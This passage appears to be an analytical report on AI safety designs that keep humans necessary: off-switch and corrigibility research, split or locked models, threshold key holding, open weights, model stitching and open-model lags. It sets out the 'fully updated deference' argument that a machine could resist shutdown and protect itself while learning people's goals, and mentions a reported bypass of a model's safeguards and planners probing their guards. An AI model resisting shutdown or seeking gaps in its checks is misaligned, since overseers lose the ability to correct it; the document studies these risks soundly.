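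He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module whose code people can verify, and that it should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or evade it. This is a good argument for combining deference with the division of roles. The bank's signature check doesn't depend on what the planner has learned about people's preferences, so it still works after a sign error. An incentive to defer could make a working planner less likely to look for a way around the check.

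*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to specify the right incentives directly, with a small set of values that guarantee corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in an adapted off-switch game. It also defines a working off switch as one where, if the machine waits and the human answers "off", the machine must end up off. The guarantee applies to a machine that has these values, so a programming error in them could bring Carey's problem back.

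Correction can fail without a programming error too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape from blocks. At one point, the shape she wants needs a block at the side. The only other shape the robot considers possible needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the wrong shape a 70% probability. She places a block at the side, which was certain if she wanted the right shape and had a 50% chance if she wanted the wrong one. The robot's new probability for the right shape is

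0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

This is still below half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would only have reinforced its mistake. If the robot initially gives the right shape a probability below one third, no move she makes can correct it, however rational it assumes she is.

This happens because the robot assumes she builds as if she were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have it assume that she chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown this by placing a block on top, so a block at the side becomes a clear signal. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in a particular class of games, and they confirm the result in the block-building example. Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot would misread people who weren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot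 responds more to a person's actions either way, which gives the person more control. That is plausible for two shapes and a handful of blocks, but a payment planner would face far more possible goals, and the officer's actions would often be ambiguous.

### Fully updated deference

A machine might also foresee that it will eventually stop needing people. Suppose it thinks three goals are equally likely to be the one people want, and achieving one contributes nothing to the others. If it picks one at random, it can expect a third of the best possible result. If it lets people switch it off, they pursue the real goal themselves and achieve, say, half of what the machine could. Shutdown is better than guessing, as in the off-switch game. But the machine would expect an even better result from refusing to shut down, studying people until it knew which goal was right, and then achieving all of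 it.

A machine that defers to people because they have information it needs loses its reason to defer once it has that information, or expects to get it. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, illustrates the danger with a machine that is unsure only about which colour of paperclip people prefer. It asks, is told red, and turns everything into red paperclips. It could not learn the real goal because that goal was never among the possibilities it considered.

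Russell replied to the post with several objections, and Yudkowsky answered most of them:

- Russell said that the paperclip machine could exist only if its designers had given every reasonable goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people can currently state would settle on something far from human values.
- Russell said that a small error might not matter. If the machine's final goal still gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, that would probably be much better than they could manage alone. Yudkowsky did not expect the error to be small.
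- Russell said that a machine that can still learn more about people's goals will generally act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that it stops exploring once it doesn't expect further evidence to settle its remaining doubts, even if it is still uncertain. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to protect itself in the meantime.
- Russell also said that continuing to observe people is itself an action. Unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine should ask permission for that as well. The post includes no answer from Yudkowsky on this point.

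The blog post concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell accepts that a machine with a fixed, known objective has no incentive to let people switch it off, but he disputes that a well-designed machine would become certain of a bad objective. Yudkowsky goes further and says that even a perfect learning rule would make correction unnecessary without making the machine correctable.

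Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on the question of dependence. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to consult people while it is ignorant, but in the payment example that reason fades well before the machine knows everything. The approach still has some value, and some of its defenders regard it as a stopgap that makes machines safer while they still misunderstand what people want. But a designer who needs the human decision to remain necessary can't rely on uncertainty alone.

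It is also unclear how to build such a machine with current methods. Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to give a deep-learning system uncertainty about a human's goals, and Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. The computation has become easier. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut its complexity by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a rational human. *The Oversight Game* describes a later system, AssistanceZero, that helped effectively in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider exact solutions intractable in general.

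### Human-kept memory and human judgement

Some proposals give humans a role that is meant to stay necessary however much the machine learns. Two of these, Peace Treaty Architecture and "Amplified Alignment", are unreviewed essays posted online, without controlled evidence that either design works.

Peace Treaty Architecture argues against relying on control, because the better an AI follows instructions, the less it needs the people who give them. Even a perfectly obedient AI could leave people with nothing to do. Its alternative is to make people and AI depend on each other. The AI loses its memory after every session, and a human partner records what matters and passes it to the next one. Robot bodies are shared equipment that the AI uses when necessary. Resetting would supposedly give the AI less reason to preserve itself or accumulate power, and the human partner would gain a purpose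 if paid work became scarce.

For the payment system, the officer might keep the notes on which suppliers had changed banks and which invoices were in dispute. Without them, the planner would be less capable because it would treat every batch as its first. But nothing in the design prevents a short program from loading the same notes from a database at the start of each session. The essay calls the human role structurally necessary and reports that the method has worked across more than thirty sessions with a language model. Those sessions don't show that the human was needed, which would require a comparison with automatic storage.

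The proposal also gives the AI an encrypted private memory that the human partner maintains but can't read. This is meant to make the partnership fair, and people could open the memory only through a legal process. It makes the design less safe, because the partner would pass notes to the next session without knowing what instructions they contained. Mutual dependence also brings back the problem that Sienicki and Sienicki described, since a company that relies on its AI will hesitate to switch it off.

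"Amplified Alignment" proposes withholding judgement from an AI instead of memory. The AI could measure things, but only people could decide whether it was doing well. A more capable system is supposed to understand this dependence better and so become more firmly aligned. The author also argues that the AI could never be sure what it would lose by harming people, because nobody knows the limits of what they might become. The author, who developed the text with a language model, admits that the design would need outside restrictions at first, that existing models couldn't be converted to it, and that it would need nationwide coordination, which somebody could manipulate.

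The claim that dependence grows with ability contradicts the off-switch game, where the value of a human decision falls as the machine learns to predict it. A system that has seen enough human evaluations can train a second model to imitate them. Developers already do something similar when they train models on human feedback, because asking people to judge every answer would be slow and expensive. The proposal forbids the AI to substitute its own judgement, but this is a rule about behaviour that its developers could drop. The argument about human potential is at most a reason to keep people alive and well, not a reason to give them the final decision on anything.

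Companies would have commercial reasons to automate both jobs, just as they have reasons to remove the officer from routine payments. A designer could make automation harder by encrypting the planner's notes with a key that only the officer holds, or by having the executor reject any plan without a signed human evaluation. Software could enforce either requirement, but it would be checking for a key or a signature, and the officer could have a script supply both.

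## The case for components that can work alone

The designs described so far add a dependency and are meant to stop anyone from removing it. Conventional engineering mostly avoids such dependencies, because engineers want parts that they can test, replace and switch off one at a time. A part that works in only one combination usually causes trouble later.

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, require this of systems built from several AI components and call it interoperable modularity. Every component must declare its inputs and outputs, have no hidden dependencies, and be testable both alone and with the others. In their hypothetical hospital, one component looks for anomalies in patients' vital signs, another writes clinical summaries and a third alerts staff. The components exchange data only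 through a central coordinator, so the hospital can install a better summariser by changing a configuration file, and a fault in the new one doesn't affect the alerts.

The same framework requires human approval for every high-risk action, so it doesn't reject all dependence. The finance officer's signature would satisfy the framework, because the dependency is declared and another officer could sign instead. A secret key or a missing half of a model can also be declared, but its designer doesn't want it to be replaceable.

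### Testing a part that only runs inside the whole

Testers usually test components before the whole system is ready. For example, they give the payment planner invented invoices and connect the executor to a fake bank. These stand-ins only need to be realistic enough for the test. Designers of dependent components try to make stand-ins fail so that thieves cannot use a stolen component, but this also makes testing harder.

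How much harder a component is to test depends on what it is missing. A planner without bank credentials is as easy to test as any other planner. A locked model is easy to test for anyone with the key. A split model is difficult because nobody can write down in advance what activations Alice's layers should produce, so a meaningful test needs Bob's layers too. If the final answer is wrong, the tester can't easily tell whose layers caused the error. If Bob retrains his share, the old test results no longer apply to the combined model.

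Dependence also complicates safety cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that a manufacturer build its safety case from its suppliers' cases, but a supplier of half a model could say very little about how its half will behave.

The answer is to give auditors the missing part, or at least let them use it. Partners can run a split model together for a test, and the owner of a locked model can issue a temporary key. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised something similar for models it hosts. US government evaluators would get early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from Anthropic staff. But auditors would still be testing on the owner's terms. An auditor who kept a complete copy would be another target for theft, so tests of a valuable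 model should run on machines that the owner or partners protect.

### Guards instead of missing parts

Testing alone can't settle whether a system is safe enough. An automotive engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than eleven years to cover that many hours once. Engineers of critical systems therefore also need to know how a system works and how it fails, and nobody knows this in enough detail for a large neural network.

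In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) respond by proposing to trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems. A guard for the payment planner might be a short program that blocks any payment above $30,000 or to an account the company has never used. People can understand that program completely. The planner can be a complete, ordinary model that the company tests in isolation and replaces when a better one appears.

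In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) admit that guards for language models will often have to use AI too. They want such guards to differ from the systems they check and to be demonstrably more reliable. A telecoms engineer in the interview study wanted separate AI systems to generate the guard and the code it guards, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only testers of their own work.

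This is a serious alternative to dependence for preventing accidents. It doesn't protect against a thief or customer who has a complete copy of the planner and can run it without the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider AI takeover a remote threat. Someone who expects a planner to search for gaps in its guard would trust a short list of rules less.

### When the missing part goes missing

A system that needs more parts has more ways to stop. Suppose a split model needs five partners, and each partner's computers work 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five partners' computers are working at once 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1% of the time. The model is then unavailable for about 18 days a year, while a complete model on one partner's computers would be unavailable for fewer than four days.

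Backups help only if they don't share a weakness with the primary systems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov write in *Mitigating potential deviations* that backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones in the North American blackout of 2003.

Failures can also spread to people who weren't part of the original design. If a fault in one small program stops the payment company from checking signatures for a week, suppliers don't get paid and may stop deliveries. Once the service is back, the officer has to approve a week's invoices in a hurry, which weakens the human check and makes a forged invoice more likely to get through.

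An AI product that depends on a remote service can stop working when that service ends. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of Moxie, an AI robot for children, ran out of money after an investor withdrew. Its *Closing FAQs* told owners that the robot would lose all its interactive and learning functions, probably within days. Repairs, warranties and the parents' app would end too, and the company couldn't offer refunds. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), parents lost several hundred dollars and had to explain to their children that a companion was essentially dying.

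The Humane AI Pin, a $699 wearable device (Consumer Reports, *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?*), lasted less than a year. It first shipped in April 2024, and Humane wound down the business as part of a deal with HP (Fortune, 2025). Owners had ten days to download their data before Humane deleted it, according to Engadget's *All of Humane's AI pins will stop working in 10 days*. After 28 February 2025, the pin could no longer make calls, send texts or answer questions. Humane said offline features "like battery level" would still work (Gruber, 2025). Only customers whose pins had shipped since mid-November could get a refund.

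These companies put the AI on their own servers largely for ordinary product reasons rather than safety. A safety measure that relies on a remote part would fail its users in the same way if whoever held that part went bankrupt.

In 2026 a holder stopped supplying a service because of a government order. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access returned nearly three weeks later, on 1 July.

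The practical losses were probably small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) pointed out that hardly any company could have built its business on models that were only days old, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But customers had no say and almost no warning. The chief executive of a security company complained in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that "a technology hundreds of millions already used" had been "revoked inside ninety minutes".

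A supporter of dependence could reasonably count this episode as a success. The government believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and a single order removed the model from use worldwide the same evening. No order could have done that to copies on customers' own computers. The order was also very blunt, since its restriction on foreigners stopped Americans from using the model too.

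### Fallback and escrow

A designer can reduce the harm from an outage by deciding beforehand what the system will do when a part is missing. Kang and colleagues call for degraded modes in which a system stops automating, switches to safer defaults or does less. In their example, when a diagnostic system's confidence is too low to suggest a diagnosis, it lists only possible conditions and further tests. Similarly, when no officer is available, the payment executor could pay approved recurring bills and hold everything else.

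The fallback has to permit less than normal operation in the respects that matter for safety. If the executor paid every invoice whenever the signature service was down, a fraudster would only need to take the service down. Stopping payments leads to late fees, but some systems can't simply stop. A medical device that shuts itself off, for example, may injure the patient.

For a permanent loss, the usual remedy is escrow. The holder deposits the missing part with an independent party, which releases it if, say, the holder goes bankrupt. Moxie's owners got something similar by luck. Embodied had told them that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally, but it then released software that let them run the robot from a server at home, according to its *OpenMoxie Release*. Owners had to update their robots before the company's servers closed at the end of January and install the software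 without customer support. A proper escrow agreement wouldn't have depended on a failing company's staff finishing the work in time.

Escrow is riskier when the missing part was withheld for safety. If the agent gives the key or the missing layers to every customer, each of them has a standalone model and the safeguard is permanently lost. The agent should instead pass the part to a successor who takes over the holder's duties. Until then, the deposit is another copy that somebody has to guard.

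### The power of whoever holds the key

Whoever holds the missing part of a dependent component can stop a dangerous use, but also has power over every other user. A company that dislikes its software supplier can usually look for another, but the designer of a dependent component wants only one supplier of the missing part. The Fable 5 episode shows three uses of this power, although Anthropic withheld a complete service rather than a key.

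A holder's refusal may be someone else's decision. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process, and said the directive had not followed one. It complied anyway. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little notice.

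The holder can also change the price. A week after the model returned, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It postponed the change by a few days after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). An Anthropic engineer said subscribers would get the model back when capacity allowed, so the reason may have been a shortage of computers, but a customer without an alternative has to pay whatever the reason.

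The holder can also watch how the component is used. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. This is a sensible security measure, though the company admits it is a real drawback with customers. The same records could reveal a customer's business to anyone who obtained them. A holder who only supplies a key would see less than one who runs the model, but would still learn who used it and when.

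European reactions to the suspension were divided. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, a researcher says most European businesses still put performance ahead of independence.

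### Three holders out of five

Nobody has to trust a single key holder. Kang and colleagues already require a second clinician to co-sign prescriptions for the riskiest drugs. A threshold rule extends this to larger groups by letting any k of n key holders authorise a use.

If any three of five holders can authorise an action, the system still works when two are ill, bankrupt or stubborn. But any three can also collude to authorise anything, or block everything by refusing. The table assumes that each holder is available 95% of the time and has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others.

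| Holders needed | Holders who can be absent | Chance that enough are available | Chance that enough are corrupt to authorise misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 | over 99.99% | 22.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 77.4% | 0.00003% |

A three-of-five rule is more available and harder to corrupt than a single holder, who would be available 95% of the time and have a 5% chance of being corrupt. The strict rule of Martic and colleagues (bottom row), where everyone must consent, would make the system very hard to corrupt but unavailable almost a quarter of the time.

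The holders can share a key by hiding it in a curve. If the key is 7, the curve can be a random parabola that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + x². The five holders receive its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can calculate the key. Two points fit a different parabola for every possible key, so two holders learn nothing about the key, provided the arithmetic wraps round as it did for Alice and Bob.

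But once three holders have put the key together, whoever receives it can keep it. For the payment system, it would be better if each holder signed separately and the executor counted the signatures. Then nobody has the complete key, and the holders decide again each time.

The favourable numbers depend on the holders failing independently, but in practice they may not. For example, customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms lost it along with everyone else. Five key holders in one country could all receive the same order at once. Holders in different countries, with different funding and technical systems, would be harder to stop or corrupt together, but slower to agree in an emergency.

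### The argument for open weights

Advocates of open-weight models object to gatekeepers, even when control is divided among five of them. Someone who has downloaded a complete model can keep using it when the developer goes bankrupt, raises the price or receives a government order. Researchers can examine the parameters, change them and repeat an old experiment on the same version. Research on dependence also benefits from this access. Long and colleagues needed the parameters of Llama and Qwen, two families of open-weight models, to test their changing model pieces. Independent use also limits the concentration of power, because a university or a small company can build on a model without asking anyone.

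Open weights don't entirely remove dependence on the developer. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns in The Decoder's report that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing them. If the releases stopped, users would keep their old models but fall behind.

The standard reply is that nobody can recall a released model, whereas someone who wrongly withholds one can correct the mistake, as the US government did with Fable 5 after less than three weeks. This difference is a strong reason for caution with a model that can do new and serious harm.

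Preventing harm is a weaker reason for making a component dependent when other models can do the same harm. Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its product, tested whether other models could produce the one attack demonstration that had come out of the reported bypass. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could. Suspending Fable 5 therefore did not keep that ability from anyone who could use one of those models.

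## Whether the missing part can be obtained elsewhere

How much protection a missing part gives depends on the easiest way to replace it or do without it. Someone who lacks the part can recreate it by retraining, substitute a part from another source, or get a whole new system that makes the component unnecessary. A company could therefore make half a model very hard to complete and still protect nothing, because a thief might download a different model and ignore the stolen half. The completion figures from 2018 and 2026 cover only retraining.

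### Rare parts and common parts

Suppose the payment planner took $100 million to train and a programmer can write the executor for $5,000. A thief who steals only the planner can complete the system for $5,000 or less, since the planner can probably write the executor itself. If the thief steals only the executor, they have a small program that sends whatever payments it receives, and obtaining a planner could cost up to $100 million. Withholding the planner therefore provides far more protection than withholding the executor.

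But the $100 million is only an upper limit. If a free open-weight model can plan payments equally well, the thief needs only a computer to run it on. Planning supplier payments isn't especially hard for a current model, so the company's planner may have been replaceable on the day its training ended. A component's rarity depends on what other people have built and published, so it can disappear even if the component itself doesn't change.

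Bank credentials are rare for a different reason. They are just a few lines of text, but only the bank can issue ones that work.

### Joining layers from different models

In a split model, Alice might try to replace Bob's layers with the later layers of another model. Researchers have done nearly the same thing to compare networks, using a method called model stitching. They take the early layers of one trained network and the later layers of another, freeze both, and train a thin joining layer between them. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses joining layers that can line up the two halves but are too weak to do the task themselves. It measures success by the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the later layers. If that network gets 24% of images wrong and the stitched one gets 27% wrong,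 the penalty is three percentage points.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this with pairs of language models, one small and one larger, from the same family and with the same training data. Their joining layer is

h ↦ hP + b

where h is the list of activations at the join, P is a matrix and b is a list of numbers to add. They trained P and b to make the converted activations resemble the ones the receiving model produces for the same text. This takes much less computation than training on the final prediction. The table shows the loss when predicting the next token, where lower is better.

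| Pair (small / large) | Small alone | Large alone | Starts in small, ends in large | Starts in large, ends in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million / 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small / medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion / 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to the originals and take them as evidence that small and large models share many features. The results are discouraging for Alice, because every stitched model did worse than the small model alone, although one GPT-2 combination came very close. The Gemma model that starts small and ends large has a perplexity of about 27, compared with about 12 for the complete small model. If Alice can download a complete model related to hers, she would do better to use it whole.

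She could also keep training after joining the halves, and a borrowed part might reduce the work involved. The same researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into recognisable features. The larger Pythia model's autoencoder needed 30–50% less computation to reach high accuracy when it started from a converted copy of the smaller model's autoencoder than when it started from random numbers. An autoencoder isn't a layer of the model, so borrowed layers may not bring the same reduction. But layers from a related model might be a better starting point than the random numbers Martic and colleagues used to fill their missing layers.

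The choice of where to join also makes some difference. *KLAS* (2026) joins early blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to later blocks of Llama 3.2 3B at the point where the two models' internal next-token predictions are most alike. It was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions. Answers were scored by how many words they share with a reference answer, which is a rough measure. A combination with 2.6 billion parameters scored 0.645, slightly higher than the 0.631 scored by a 2.7-billion-parameter combination made with an older method that picks the join by counting layers.

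A more flexible joining layer doesn't necessarily work better. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares three kinds on image tasks. A small nonlinear network generally did best, and a purely linear layer did somewhat worse. The most flexible method, adapting one of the first model's own layers, often did worse than the small network. A slight mismatch may help by letting the two models contribute different information.

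Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitching small image networks together could reach high accuracy even when the first network had already processed the image well past the point where the second one took over. They suspect that the joining layer finds some input that happens to give similar results, rather than reproducing the input the later layers normally receive. This makes stitching a doubtful way to measure how similar two networks are, but that wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a working model.

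Both language-model experiments used closely related models, which is the easy case for replacing a missing part. If a company splits its large planner but publishes a smaller model from the same family, that smaller model may be the best available source of replacement parts.

### Whether networks converge

The missing part would be much easier to find elsewhere if all good models came to represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening and called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that models converge on a shared representation as they grow and improve, even if they have different designs and one learns from text and the other from images. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether two models place the same items close together. If the hypothesis were true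 in a strong form, substitutes for the missing part would become more common with every new generation of models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that much of the apparent agreement between models comes from how it is measured. Making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity score. They corrected for this by using shuffled data to estimate the score each pair of networks would get by chance. Most of the convergence in overall layout then disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

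Two planners might therefore both treat a plumber's invoice as most similar to an electrician's, even though the numbers one planner uses to store these invoices are completely different from the other's. Bob's layers calculate with particular numbers, so another model's layers aren't a ready replacement just because both models treat the same items as similar.

The correction hasn't settled the matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons changed two things at once. The local measures used relations between items, whereas the global ones depended on the geometry of the whole representation, so the difference between their results could come from either change. On current evidence, Alice has little reason to expect that any good model will supply the layers she lacks.

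### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation avoids the problem of fitting parts together by training a new model, the student, to produce outputs similar to those collected from another model, the teacher. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters, so splitting or locking them doesn't prevent distillation. The risk depends on how many answers the complete system gives, and to whom. If Alice supplies the invoices and gets the finished payment plans back, then after a year of normal cooperation she has a large set of examples for training a replacement for the whole planner.

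Limits on use can slow distillation. Wong and colleagues capped the number of inputs Bob could send through Alice's first block for this reason. But a company that sells its planner's answers to thousands of customers can't set the cap very low. According to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), AI companies object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it's unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters. Customers who ignore those terms can still distill the model.

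In distillation, a student model can learn only what the teacher model's answers contain. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the strongest open-weight model so far at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading US models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. This explanation would make sense if the US models refuse most such requests, since a refusal gives the student no examples to learn from. However, the gap is weak evidence of how Moonshot trained its model.

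If the explanation is right, withholding dangerous answers from the public also withholds them from students, so the missing ability stays rare for longer than ordinary abilities such as planning payments.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone who can wait may not need the stolen component, because an open-weight model with the same abilities may soon appear. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day of that period, it measured the lag back to the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag grew to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was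 three months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public, possibly because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber abilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older,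 and V4-Pro did worse. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a compatible view of GLM-5.2, judging it probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

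Later figures fall in much the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its results, reports a lag of about seven months in September on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

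| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General index, average since January | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks, two models | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General index | 3 months, or 6 for US models |

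These figures show how old a closed model was when an open-weight model caught up with it, but not how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. According to @IT, Meta has moved from open to closed releases, Moonshot tightened its licence terms with Kimi K3, and companies now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its parameters. If this continues, substitutes will become rarer.

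A substitute doesn't have to match the best closed model if an older level of ability is enough for the job. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone planning such attacks doesn't need to steal and complete a better model. A substitute doesn't always need a data centre either. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year or less.

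### A falling price

Even if no substitute appears, retraining the missing part gets cheaper because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. A part made in 2026 can be recreated in 2028 using newer methods.

Suppose completing a model costs $40 million today and the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. If the price of computation stays the same, completion costs about $13 million after one year and $4.4 million after two. This also assumes that completion remains the same fraction of the cost of training the whole model, which nobody has tested over time.

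Training a new model also gets cheaper. If the original cost $100 million, an equivalent would cost about $33 million after a year, less than it would have cost to complete the stolen half at the start. A thief who waits that long could train a new model without using the stolen half.

Published estimates of the rate vary a lot. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months since 2012. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated a halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The same $40 million would then fall as follows:

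| Computation needed halves every | Fall per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7-fold | $24 million | $14 million |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | $22 million | $12 million |
| 7.6 months (the illustration) | 3-fold | $13 million | $4.4 million |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | $7.6 million | $1.4 million |

An adversary with $5 million has to wait for the completion cost to halve three times, which takes 15 months at the fastest of these rates and four years at the slowest. A designer who promises a split model will be safe for three years is therefore guessing, unless the completion cost starts far above what any likely adversary can spend.

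### When the delay is long enough

The delay lasts as long as the fastest route the thief can afford. Suppose a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws leaks without a part it needs. Retraining would take the thief nine months, but an open-weight model with the same ability will appear in five. Software companies then have five months to fix the flaws, whereas a leak of the complete model would have given them none. Doubling the retraining time would not lengthen the delay, because the open-weight model would still appear in five months. AISI similarly describes the time open-weight models take to catch up as preparation time for people who defend computer systems.

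The owner may need only five months of protection. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief has little reason to complete the stolen half. The world still has to deal with what such models can do, but the owner's component is no longer the easiest way to get that ability.

Dependence delays a thief longer if the missing part contains something that other developers don't have. In the 2018 experiments, the game-playing agent Rainbow was much harder to complete without its record of past play. A planner trained on a company's private payment records might be hard to replace for the same reason, provided the thief doesn't get the records too. The delay is also longer if few outsiders can query the complete system, so that nobody can collect enough examples for distillation, and if the owner hasn't published a closely related model.

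For most general abilities, these conditions hold for months at best. The owner of a system that relies on them needs a plan for how to use that time, such as fixing known flaws or replacing the keys.

Nobody can obtain the company's bank credentials or the finance officer's signature by training a model or downloading an open-weight one, even as computation gets cheaper. Both can remain necessary for years, as long as the bank rejects payments without them and the company doesn't give them to the planner to save time.

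## Enforcing the rule through law, standards and testing

A company can end its planner's dependence by giving it the bank credentials, and its suppliers might not find out until a large payment is misdirected. Outsiders who want to rely on the dependence need a rule that requires it and a way to check it. The rule could be that the planner must be technically unable to work alone. It could instead leave the technical design unrestricted and make somebody responsible for proper use, as almost all existing law does.

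### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals at length with AI that one company makes and another builds into something else. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission uses the same recital to classify agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the rules for models and systems both apply to it.

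The legal distinction between a model and a system has little to do with dependence. An open-weight model that starts with one command is legally just a model, and it becomes part of a system once someone adds a chat window.

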